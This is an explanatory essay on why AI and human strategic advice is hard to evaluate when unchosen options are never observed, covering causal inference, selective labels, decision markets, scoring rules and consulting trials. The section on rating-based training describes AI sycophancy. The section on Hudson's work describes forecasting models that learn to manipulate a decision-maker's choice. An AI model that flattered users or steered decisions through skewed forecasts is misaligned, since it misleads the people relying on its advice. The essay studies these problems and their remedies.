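# Evaluating AI strategic and policy advice when the unchosen option is never observed

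## Why is advice hard to evaluate when only one option is tried?

Companies, governments and individuals now ask AI systems what they should do, as well as what is true. A board may ask whether to enter a market, or a minister whether to reform a public service. An adviser, which may be a person or an AI system, recommends an option, and the decision-maker chooses one and is responsible for the choice. An evaluator who later judges whether the advice was good faces a problem much older than AI, because nobody saw what would have happened under the options the decision-maker didn't choose.

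Evaluating advice requires comparing the outcome of the chosen option with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under an option that the decision-maker did not choose. Only the first can be observed. By contrast, a programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a teacher can mark a sum against an answer sheet.

### Potential outcomes

Suppose an adviser tells a firm to enter a new market. The firm enters and earns 4 million. If it had stayed out, it would have earned either 2 million or 6 million.

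| | Earnings if the firm enters | Earnings if it stays out | Effect of entering | The advice to enter was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4 (seen) | 2 (never seen) | +2 | good |
| Case B | 4 (seen) | 6 (never seen) | −2 | bad |

The firm's accounts are the same in both cases. An evaluator who liked the plan from the start will tend to imagine case A, and one who disliked it will tend to imagine case B. Each then grades the adviser mostly on what they believed before seeing the advice or the evidence.

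Statisticians call the two earnings figures in each row potential outcomes. Each option has one, but we only ever see the outcome of the chosen option. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stated the idea in general form, building on earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin. For a unit u, such as a firm, a pupil or a country, and two possible treatments, t and c, Y(u, t) is the result under t and Y(u, c) is the result under c. The effect of t compared with c is the difference Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). Nobody can observe both results for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program and takes a test at the end. There is no score for the same child after a year on the standard program.

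Holland described two ways around the problem. The "scientific" solution assumes that things stay the same. If a piece of laboratory equipment gave a certain reading yesterday without the treatment, it would give the same reading today, so one new measurement with the treatment is enough. The "statistical" solution estimates the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. Some units get the treatment and others get the control, and the difference between the two group averages estimates the average effect, provided the experimenter assigns the units properly. Both solutions depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly. A chain with 200 shops can use the statistical solution by trying a new layout in half of them, but a firm deciding whether to merge with its largest rival is a single unit and can't be split into two groups.

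### Selective observation

Evaluators often look at an adviser's track record rather than a single case, but that record is incomplete because decision-makers do not follow every recommendation.

Suppose an adviser backs 60 projects. The decision-maker adopts 40, and 30 of those succeed. The success rate among adopted projects is 75%, but the other 20 projects have no results. The adviser's success rate across all 60 would be 50% (30 out of 60) if all 20 would have failed, and 83% (50 out of 60) if all 20 would have succeeded. The record doesn't show where in that range the true rate falls.

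The true rate is (40/60 × 75%) + (20/60 × q), where q is the success rate that the rejected projects would have had. Since q can be anything from 0 to 100%, the range for the true rate is one third wide, equal to the share of projects that the decision-maker turned down. A longer record would not narrow the range, which would still run from 50% to 83% with 6,000 projects in the same proportions. The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains how the economist Charles Manski derived worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990, by filling in the unseen cases with the lowest possible values and then with the highest.

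To get a narrower answer, the evaluator has to assume something about q. The 75% figure is based on the assumption that the rejected projects were as good as the adopted ones, which would be reasonable if the decision-maker had chosen projects at random. If the decision-maker screened out weak projects, q might be 30%, and the adviser's rate would be 60%. If the decision-maker turned down good projects because they were unfamiliar, q might be 90%, and the adviser's rate would be 80%. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

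Comparing each rejected project with a similar adopted one can also mislead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a decision-maker, such as a judge, may act on information missing from the written record. Two cases that look the same on paper can therefore differ in whatever led the judge to treat them differently.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzes an experiment in which a judge decided some cases with AI recommendations and some without. The judge disagreed with the AI in more than 25% of the cases, and in those cases the result of following the AI was missing. The analysis could therefore give only bounds on how the AI alone would have compared with the judge. Those bounds tend to be narrow where the judge and the AI agree. This makes an adviser who often disagrees with the decision-maker, and so might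 have something to add, harder to evaluate than one who mostly recommends what the decision-maker would have done anyway.

Even an exact success rate would not show whether the advice was good, because a project can succeed and still earn less than the same money would have earned elsewhere.

### Recommendations and forecasts

A forecast describes what will happen. If an adviser gives a 70% chance that a product will sell 10,000 units in its first year, the evaluator can wait a year and apply a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a grade from the forecast and the observed result.

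The advice "launch the product" rests on forecasts of what will happen if the firm launches and if it doesn't. If the firm launches, the second forecast can never be scored, because its outcome is never observed. The advice also depends on a comparison between the options, a set of goals, and an assumption about how the firm will carry out the plan.

Different goals can reverse a recommendation even when the forecasts are the same. Suppose the adviser expects a launch to earn 10 million or lose 2 million with equal probability, for an average gain of 4 million, while holding back would bring a certain 3 million. A firm that wants the highest average gain should launch, but one whose bank will call in its loans after any loss should hold back. An evaluator who marks the advice as wrong may only be disagreeing about how much risk to take.

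The assumption about execution causes a different dispute. An adviser might assume that an experienced manager will run a product launch, and the firm might then give the job to whoever is free. If the product fails, each can blame the other, and the sales figures are consistent with either explanation. Accurate forecasts are still evidence in an adviser's favor, but they can only be checked for the options the firm took, and the adviser could be wrong about the rest.

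### What makes strategic decisions harder

These problems apply to a doctor's advice as much as to a general's, but doctors see many similar patients, and medical researchers can run trials. A government rarely reorganizes its probation service, and each war happens only once, so there is no population of similar cases to average over.

Opponents who react also undermine the other solution. Holland's example of stable laboratory equipment requires that the result not depend on when the experiment takes place and that earlier rounds not affect later ones. But a competitor who has been through one price war prepares for the next. To estimate the result of the rejected option, an evaluator must also guess how the opponent would have responded to it.

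A British reform that Gilbert (2026) uses as a warning in *How AI can transform policymaking* had both long delays and disputed goals. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion program that split the probation service in two and put 21 private companies in charge of low- and medium-risk offenders. The contracts paid by results, but data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute a change to any one company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

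An evaluator could call that a small success by counting the people who reoffend, but would call it a failure by counting crimes. Gilbert firmly considers it a failure, because the rise in crimes far outweighed the fall in people reoffending. But neither figure strictly measures the reform's effect, because reoffending might have changed without it. A pilot could have provided a comparison, but the ministry skipped it.

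Existing theory does not yet cover cases like this one. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies formal tests that compare a decision-maker with an adviser who proposes alternatives. It assumes that results appear immediately, and leaves open what to do when results emerge gradually or when groups want different things.

### Why an AI trained on ratings inherits the problem

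Developers commonly train conversational AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers typically train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the AI system to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

When raters can check an answer, a high rating is a reasonable sign that the answer is correct. But a person who rates advice on entering a market does so years before the firm's results come in, and will never see the results of staying out. The rating therefore reflects only how convincing the advice looked to that person, given their prior beliefs. Training on many such ratings pushes the AI toward advice that raters find convincing, whether or not it is right. It can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

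Developers also use AI judges, language models that grade other models' output, often by applying written criteria or picking the better of two answers. An AI judge can grade thousands of recommendations in the time a panel of experts needs for a few. Like the experts, it has no data on how the untried option would have turned out, and if its training relied on human ratings, it may favor the kinds of answers the raters preferred.

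Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. A supervisor might split a task into smaller pieces, have one AI look for flaws in another's work, or listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. Researchers can test such a method on questions where they know the answer and the supervisor does not, and count how often the supervisor ends up right. For a business strategy or a military plan, the researchers do not know the answer either, so they have to assume that a method that worked on checkable questions will work here too.

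### Leaders who have consulted AI

*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes civil servants increasingly using language models to read and analyze policy documents. There is less public evidence about AI advice on actual decisions, and two recent cases involving presidents show how little an outsider can establish.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office and spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, according to an October 2026 TIME report. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME's account. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, celebrations broke out, and Trump concluded that Grok was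 "ingenious".

The account of the meeting relies on one official who was present, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Two senior Democrats in Congress asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots and to brief them by November 11. Trump has confirmed that he uses AI but declined to tell reporters how, according to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026).

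If the account is accurate, Grok forecast one consequence of one option. The celebrations are some evidence for that forecast, although the House Judiciary Democrats' letter (2026) mentions only exiles celebrating in the United States. But the celebrations are weak evidence on whether seizing Maduro was better than leaving him in place. In July 2026 Trump still said Venezuela was not ready for elections (PBS NewsHour, 2026), and we don't know what the country would have looked like without the operation.

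The same letter cites a CNN report about a kind of error that is easier to catch. The US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship that an intelligence report had linked to a nuclear weapons program. Officials then discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They could catch the mistake in time because a claim about cargo is already true or false before anyone acts on it.

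In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted an answer from Google's Gemini to defend his practice of having the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Critics feared for the agencies' independence. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that the answer relied on the law that places the agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini. One said Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate, and another accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law.

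Lee had been calling for such attendance since January, so the answer he posted in October cannot have prompted the policy. It is not publicly known whether he consulted an AI earlier. The conflicting answers are less contradictory than they look, because whether the law permits attendance is a separate question from whether attendance is wise. The second depends on how much weight to give to independence and on what the agencies will do over several years. Politicians on both sides of the Korean dispute got an answer they could use. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis.

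### Three routes to an evaluation

Evaluators can deal with the missing outcome in three broad ways. One is to use real outcomes, either by checking track records or by running experiments in which some people or firms receive advice and others do not. This provides the strongest evidence, but mainly for decisions that are repeated and produce results quickly.

For decisions that happen only once, evaluators can look for a proxy, a measurable substitute for the outcome they cannot observe. Past decisions, wargames and simulated economies all provide one. The grade then depends on how well the proxy matches the world, and an adviser who shares the assumptions of whoever built the proxy will score well even where those assumptions are wrong.

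The remaining approach, called process-based evaluation, is to judge advice by its evidence, reasoning, and treatment of the alternatives rather than by what happened afterward. Evaluators can do this as soon as they receive the advice because they don't need to observe an outcome. But if they favor advice they already agreed with, there is no outcome to check their judgment against.

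## Can a track record show which adviser knows more?

The most direct way to use real outcomes is to compare track records. For example, a government makes decisions for years while an opposition party recommends something else, and voters want to know which side understands the world better.

Yakov Babichenko modeled this mathematically in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*. In every round, the decision-maker (the government) and the adviser (the opposition) each pick one of n options. The evaluator sees both picks, but only the result of the decision-maker's. One side knows everything the other knows, plus something that would sometimes lead to a better choice, and the evaluator doesn't know which side that is. The model's assumptions favor the evaluator, because everyone agrees on what a good result is and the record can be as long as anyone likes.

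### Honest choices can leave the same record

Suppose the adviser and the decision-maker each pick the option they think is best. A safe option always earns 2, and a risky one earns 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so the risky option is better when its chance of success is above 50%. Babichenko describes two worlds in which the two sides make the same choices equally often, but the adviser knows more in one world and the decision-maker knows more in the other. The last two columns show how likely the risky option is to succeed, given everything the better informed side knows.

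| Share of rounds | Decision-maker picks | Adviser recommends | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | safe | safe | 0% | 40% |
| 1/3 | safe | risky | 80% | 40% |
| 1/3 | risky | risky | 80% | 80% |

The evaluator sees the risky option's results only in the bottom row, where it succeeds 80% of the time in both worlds. The two records therefore look the same, however many rounds are played. But in the middle row, following the adviser would have earned an average of 2.6 instead of 2 if the adviser knows more, and only 1.8 if the decision-maker knows more.

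### A test for simultaneous choices

Babichenko's main results assume that both sides, rather than behaving honestly, choose whatever helps them win the evaluator's verdict, which is all they care about. He concentrates on scoring tests, in which a fixed formula gives every round a score. The evaluator selects the decision-maker if the average score is above zero and the adviser if it is below zero. A rule set in advance settles ties.

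When both sides choose at the same time, one such test does identify the better informed side. Let u be the observed result, on a scale where every result is at least 1. The score for a round is

- u, if both sides picked the same option
- −u/(n − 1), if they picked different options.

The decision-maker wins ties, so they try to match the adviser, while the adviser tries to avoid a match. The observed result determines how much is at stake.

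The decision-maker can guarantee an average of zero by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected result, which means choosing the best option least often. A decision-maker who is better informed than the adviser knows what the adviser believes, so they can calculate the right probabilities for those beliefs and keep the average at zero, which counts as a win for them. A better informed adviser can sometimes distinguish two situations that look the same to the decision-maker but have different best options. The decision-maker has to use the same probabilities in both, so those probabilities are wrong in at least one, and the adviser can exploit the mistake to push the average below zero.

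The test can take a long time. For a record of T rounds, Babichenko selects the decision-maker if the total score is at least −T^(3/4), to allow for some bad luck. If a better informed adviser gains 0.1 points per round on average, the adviser's expected lead reaches T^(3/4) only after 10,000 rounds. Other thresholds would require fewer rounds, but no government makes close to 10,000 comparable strategic decisions.

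### What the test does to decisions

Suppose both sides know that option A earns 9 and option B earns 1. There is nothing left to find out, and the decision-maker should choose A every time. The test gives these scores:

| | Adviser picks A | Adviser picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker picks A | +9 | −9 |
| Decision-maker picks B | −1 | +1 |

If the decision-maker always chose A, the adviser would always name B, and the decision-maker would lose 9 points a round. Let p be the probability that the decision-maker chooses A. The average score is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 when the adviser names A, and −9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 10p when the adviser names B. Both averages are at least zero only when p = 1/10. The decision-maker then picks A, the good option, 1 time in 10 and earns 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 on average, compared with 9 for always picking A and 5 for tossing a coin.

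Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could have earned, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

The proof uses a safe option worth a large number k and a risky option worth k³ if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Any test that identifies the better informed side makes the decision-maker choose at random, taking the risky option with probability 1/(1 + L), where L is a linear function of the chance of success and is never negative. When that chance is 1/k, the risky option is worth about k² on average, far more than the safe one. To earn more than half of that, the decision-maker must take the risky option more than about half the time, so L must be below about 1. Because 1/k is close to zero and L cannot become negative as the chance rises to 1, L cannot be much above 1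 when the chance is zero. The decision-maker therefore takes the risky option about half the time or more, even when it is certain to fail.

An evaluator can avoid this limit by not counting every round in the same way. Babichenko suggests running the test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and giving the decision-maker a small reward for good results in all the others. In the long run, almost every decision is then a good one. But the first 10,000 rounds contain only 100 test rounds, so the evaluator waits even longer for an answer.

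### Who speaks first

An opposition usually responds to what the government has already announced. When one side always speaks first, no scoring test identifies the better informed side, even with two options and the same problem in every round. Babichenko shows that under any test that might work, the side that speaks second could secure an average score of zero while knowing nothing, so ties would have to go to the side that speaks first. The score would then have to reflect which option is better, but it can't, because it can use the result of only one of them.

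There is an exception when one option is safe and earns a known amount c, as when a committee accepts or rejects a series of projects. The following test works if the adviser speaks first. The score is 0 if the decision-maker rejects the project. If the decision-maker accepts it and it earns u, the score is c − u when the adviser recommended accepting and u − c when the adviser recommended rejecting. This is the adviser's regret, the amount lost by following the recommendation instead of doing the opposite. A tie is decided in the adviser's favor.

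A better informed adviser can recommend the better option each time, which keeps average regret at or below zero and wins the verdict. A better informed decision-maker wins by accepting projects only when the adviser is wrong about them. With c = 2, the decision-maker gains a point from a project that the adviser backed and that earns 1, or from one that the adviser opposed and that earns 3. The decision-maker therefore accepts bad projects that the adviser backed, to show that the adviser was wrong, and rejects good ones that the adviser backed, because their success would count in the adviser's favor.

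Even here, no scoring test works if the decision-maker speaks first. If the decision-maker rejects a project, an adviser who knows that it would have succeeded cannot prove it. Babichenko also shows that, in this order, no test in a much wider class can both identify the better informed side and encourage the best decisions. An adviser who knows nothing can object to rejected projects in the same pattern as one who knows which would have succeeded, so the evaluator will see the same record for both.

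### Asking for forecasts

The negative results assume that the two sides reveal only their choices. If both also forecast the result of the option that the decision-maker takes, the evaluator can compare their squared errors, and the better informed side will have the smaller average in the long run. If the decision-maker forecasts 5, the adviser forecasts 8, and the result is 7, the squared errors are 4 and 1. An adviser who does not yet know the decision can give a forecast for each option. Babichenko remarks in a footnote that astute politicians often prefer to talk about counterfactuals that nobody will observe. The two sides could also take turns as decision-maker, so that the evaluator can compare the results each achieves.

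Comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one. Babichenko reviews research, starting with Sandroni's work in 2003, in which theorists found that they could not distinguish a single expert who knows the true probabilities from one who knows nothing. The uninformed expert can randomize forecasts in a way that passes any test a real expert would be sure to pass. Looser tests or extra assumptions about the world can make it possible to tell the two apart. With two experts, a test can identify the better informed one, and such tests typically also encourage both to give their most accurate forecasts.

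However, Babichenko defines "better informed" narrowly in this model. A general and a diplomat each know things the other doesn't, so neither counts as better informed, and his theorems don't establish which of them a test should select. Forecasts about the chosen option also reveal little about an adviser whose special knowledge is about the options the decision-maker keeps rejecting.

### Reweighting the record

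An evaluator can estimate what would have happened if the decision-maker had always followed the adviser, instead of asking who knows more. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, called off-policy evaluation, as judging one decision policy from data collected under another. It is useful when testing a new policy directly could cause serious harm.

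A common method is inverse-propensity weighting. The evaluator keeps only the decisions in which the decision-maker did what the adviser recommended, and divides each result by the probability that the decision-maker would do so. For N decisions, with results u and probabilities p, the estimate is

(1/N) × (the sum of u/p over the decisions that followed the advice).

If the decision-maker had a 10% chance of following the advice, each case where they followed it counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar cases where they did something else. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct, none of them is zero, and the choice did not depend on anything missing from the record.

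With 20 decisions and a 10% chance of following the adviser each time, the evaluator can expect two usable cases. Each followed success gets a weight of 10, and the total is divided by 20. The adviser's estimated success rate is therefore 0% if both cases fail, 50% if one succeeds, and 100% if both succeed. Three successes would give an impossible 150%. Dividing by the total weight instead of by 20 would prevent this, but the estimate would then just be the success rate in two or three cases. There is also a 12% chance that the decision-maker never followed the adviser, which leaves no cases to weight. If the adviser's true success rate is 60%, the original estimate has a standard deviation of about 53 percentage points. With 20,000 decisions, it would be under 2 points.

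It would also be hard to know how likely a real board was to follow a given piece of advice. Directors follow advice they find convincing rather than choosing at random. They often don't write down their reasons, and there is some advice they would never follow.

Medicine has far more data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a language model proposes candidates from 25 combinations of doses, and a separate model trained on patient outcomes picks one. The researchers trained the system on the records of 4,043 patients and evaluated it on 4,787 four-hour steps from another 500 patients. For the evaluation, they combined weighting with a model that predicts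 outcomes, a "doubly robust" method that works if either part is correct.

The system scored 0.214 higher than clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300) on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1, with later outcomes discounted slightly. If we ignore the discount, that would mean about 11 more survivors per 100 patients in a group where 15 in 100 died. An improvement that large would be remarkable, and no patient received the system's recommendations, so the estimate is better read as a reason to run a trial than as proof of a benefit.

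Pei and colleagues kept the candidates close to what clinicians already do, because estimates for rarely used treatments are mostly extrapolation. This is sensible in intensive care. But as in the experiment with the judge, an adviser who often departs from current practice is harder to evaluate.

Reweighting also assumes that the same kinds of cases would have come up under the new policy. Vo and colleagues study situations where people adapt to the policy, as when a bank changes its lending rules and customers rearrange their finances to qualify. Their method corrects for this if the bank can see applicants' finances before they adapt and knows enough about how hard those finances are to change, but a military planner rarely knows that much about an enemy.

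### Randomizing which answer a user sees

AI systems produce some of the randomness that boards and governments lack. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it draws its response at random from many possible ones. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each answer as a "micro experiment" on one user. It proposes that developers record one response the user could have received but didn't, and how likely it was compared with the response the user saw.

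Suppose a chatbot gives a founder an encouraging plan, and a blunt warning was one third as likely. Across many such pairs of responses, a developer can use the relative probabilities to estimate how warnings change what users do, even without knowing every way in which users differ. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting would work poorly here because any exact response is so improbable that its weight would be enormous. The estimate applies to warnings as the chatbot writes them, including their usual tone and detail.

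The developer still needs an outcome to measure. They can easily record whether users keep chatting, but selecting for that can encourage sycophancy, as training on ratings can. Finding out whether the founders' companies did better would take years of follow-up, much like a field trial of business advice.

Usage logs without randomization can mislead because people choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like concise writing, choose a model known for it, and then rate it highly. They propose combining a small experiment that assigns models at random, to learn how users score different outputs, with a replay of each model on stored prompts, to learn which outputs it would have produced. The large usage log can make the estimates more precise, but it can't correct the bias from users' choices by itself.

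Replay helps compare AI advisers by showing what another model would have recommended, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a company that took that advice. To find that out, the experiment must include cases where people followed similar advice, along with the results.

### Decision markets

Decision markets are designed to get honest forecasts about every option before the decision. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them in 1999. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes them as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option, and a rule for choosing an option from the final forecasts. Experts take turns revising the forecasts, and each earns a payment for improving on the previous one. In Hanson's version, the organizer cancels the markets for the options the decision-maker does not choose.

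Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this encourages lying. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market considers more likely to make a profit. The last expert to trade sees these figures:

| | Market's forecast of a profit | Expert's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

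If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 33%, the company will choose wind. The organizer will then cancel the solar market, where the expert could improve the forecast, and the expert will earn nothing. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company will choose solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast. The expert therefore gains by lying, and the company chooses the option that the expert thinks is worse.

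Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule of the usual kind gives experts in such a market a reliable reason to be honest if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. The solution Chen and colleagues describe is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by that chance, as in inverse-propensity weighting.

Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10%. An honest expert now expects to earn 0.1 × (2/9)/0.1 = 2/9 from the solar forecast, although the company will probably choose wind. An expert who lies about wind still expects 2/9 from solar, but loses 0.32 on average from the false wind forecast, for a total of about −0.10. Experts don't need to know the exact probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

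For the repair to work, the company must sometimes choose the investment it believes is worse. It can make this less likely, but the payments then become more extreme. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, the organizer multiplies the score for that option by 100. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the organizer's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A website might accept occasionally using the layout it believes is worse, but a government can't reasonably commit to a 1% chance of starting a war it believes is the worse option in order to keep its forecasters honest.

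Other designs avoid the random choice. A decision-maker can pay a single adviser a share of the result, which gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best option. This requires putting a number on every possible outcome, which is easier for profits than for the aims of a foreign policy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of proxies that the decision-maker can observe whichever option they choose. This removes the need for a random choice, but it gives experts a reason to predict the proxy well even where it differs from the real consequences.

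### Advisers who compete on accuracy

A single adviser rewarded for accuracy has another reason to mislead, because some options are easier to predict than others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has a 25% chance. Under the common logarithmic scoring rule, an honest adviser expects a score of −0.69, because the decision-maker takes the 50% option, whose outcome is harder to predict. An adviser who falsely gives that option a 20% chance steers the decision-maker to the 25% option and expects a better score, −0.56.

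Hudson proposes using two or more advisers and scoring each by its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. The resulting scores always add up to zero. An adviser no longer gains by steering the decision-maker toward a predictable option, because doing so raises the others' accuracy scores just as much. The decision-maker takes the most favorable forecast any adviser gives for each option, then chooses the option with the best one.

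The proof starts from the fact that every adviser expects a score of zero in any equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only their own forecasts. If one adviser makes a poor option look better than it is and the decision-maker takes it, another can forecast that option honestly without changing the decision, and will outscore the first. If an adviser instead makes the best option look worse than it is, a rival can describe it accurately, get the decision-maker to take it, and again score higher. In both cases an adviser could expect to score above zero, so neither case is an equilibrium. The decision-maker therefore takes the best option in every equilibrium, without having to choose at random. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

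Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose actions using the models' forecasts. Hudson let the training process account for how forecasts changed the decision, which rewarded manipulation. Models with ordinary accuracy training became very good at predicting whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The version that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced manipulation faster than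 removing the reward for it.

The theorem assumes that all the advisers have the same information, which is close to true for two copies of one model. But copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that a merger would fail, both will say so, and each will score zero. The firm will not merge and will never learn that they were wrong. When the advisers know different things, their scores could show who forecasts better, but Hudson's guarantee of honesty no longer applies.

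## Does strategic advice make businesses perform better?

Randomized trials apply Holland's "statistical" solution to advice. Researchers randomly choose which businesses get access to an adviser, then compare the two groups' average results.

### What random assignment recovers

Suppose four shop owners would earn these monthly profits, in thousands:

| Owner | Profit with the adviser | Profit without | Effect |
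|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| B | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| C | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| D | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Average | 10.5 | 10 | +0.5 |

If a researcher draws two of the four owners by lot and gives them the adviser, there are six possible pairs. Subtracting the other two owners' average profit from the pair's average gives an estimate between −2.5 and +3.5, depending on the draw. But the six estimates average exactly +0.5, the true average effect. This works because an owner's skill or enthusiasm doesn't affect who gets the adviser. With thousands of owners, a single draw would usually come close to the true effect.

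The +0.5 measures the effect of giving owners like these access to this adviser. The trial would not show that the adviser hurt B and D. It also would not show whether any single recommendation was good, because B might have received 20 suggestions and followed three of them.

Trials have one clear advantage over ratings. If an adviser only approves what the owner already planned to do, the advice changes nothing, so its estimated effect will be close to zero however much the owner enjoys it.

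### Trials of human advice

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports that free consulting for randomly chosen textile plants in India raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The sample was small, with 28 plants at 17 firms around Mumbai. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, consultants spent a month examining every plant, then four months helping the 11 treatment firms introduce 38 practices, such as recording quality defects and keeping the factory floor tidy. Defects fell by about half. The researchers estimated from these changes that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant.

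The plants in the control group also received the consultants' diagnosis and recommendations. The 17% therefore mostly measures the value of four months' help in carrying out the advice, rather than of the advice itself. There was also already good reason to expect the practices to work, because they were standard in American, European and Japanese factories. A firm deciding whether to buy its largest rival has no comparable body of experience to draw on.

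The gains lasted, at least partly. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that by 2017 the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices but still performed better than the control plants. Plants often dropped practices because managers had left or directors had too little time.

In a larger trial, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) offered a year of consulting to a group randomly chosen from 432 small and medium-sized firms in Mexico. The consulting raised productivity and return on assets. Five years later, employment at these firms was still about 57% higher than it would otherwise have been. Different firms improved different practices, including marketing, accounting and long-term planning, so the trial measured how useful the consultants were in general rather than the value of any particular plan.

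Camuffo and colleagues (2020) tested whether founders can be taught to make better decisions, rather than whether they benefit from being told what to decide. In their trial, 116 Italian startups attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. Founders in the treatment group also learned to set out why their idea should work and to test that reasoning as rigorously as a scientist would. They performed better than the control group and were more likely to switch to a different idea. This gives some support for judging advice by its reasoning, since better reasoning improved results on average, but the trial can't show which founders were right to switch.

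Some programs report much larger gains. *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a trial with 930 entrepreneurs in which businesses that received volunteer marketing mentors had monthly sales 51.7% higher and profits 35.8% higher than a control group. By comparison, *Upgrading businesses for more and modern jobs*, from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, puts the average effect of business support programs at 6% for sales and 6% to 12% for profits.

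### What Belgian tax records can and can't show

Large companies don't let researchers randomly assign them to hire a strategy consultancy, so Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023 that show which firms paid any of ten major consultancies, and how much. They found 313 firms that had a year in which they spent at least €50,000 on consulting and at least three times their average over the previous three years. They took the first such year for each firm and analyzed 296 of the firms. On average, these clients spent about €600,000 in that year, or 3% of their wage bill.

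The researchers compared the clients with firms in the same broad sector that never hired any of the ten consultancies. They weighted these firms so that, as a group, their results moved in parallel with the clients' results before the consultants arrived. Any gap that opened afterward is the estimated effect.

Clients' value added per worker rose by 3.6% relative to the comparison group, on average over five years. The standard error was 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 7%. Average wages rose by 2.7%. The effect on total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital and materials, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Princeton SPIA's *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025) calls the effects modest compared with those in India and Mexico, and suggests that Belgian firms may already have been well managed.

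This design assumes that the clients would have kept moving in parallel with the comparison firms if they had not hired consultants. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, but that check is useless here because the weighting forces them to match. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may partly reflect which firms hire consultants, and when.

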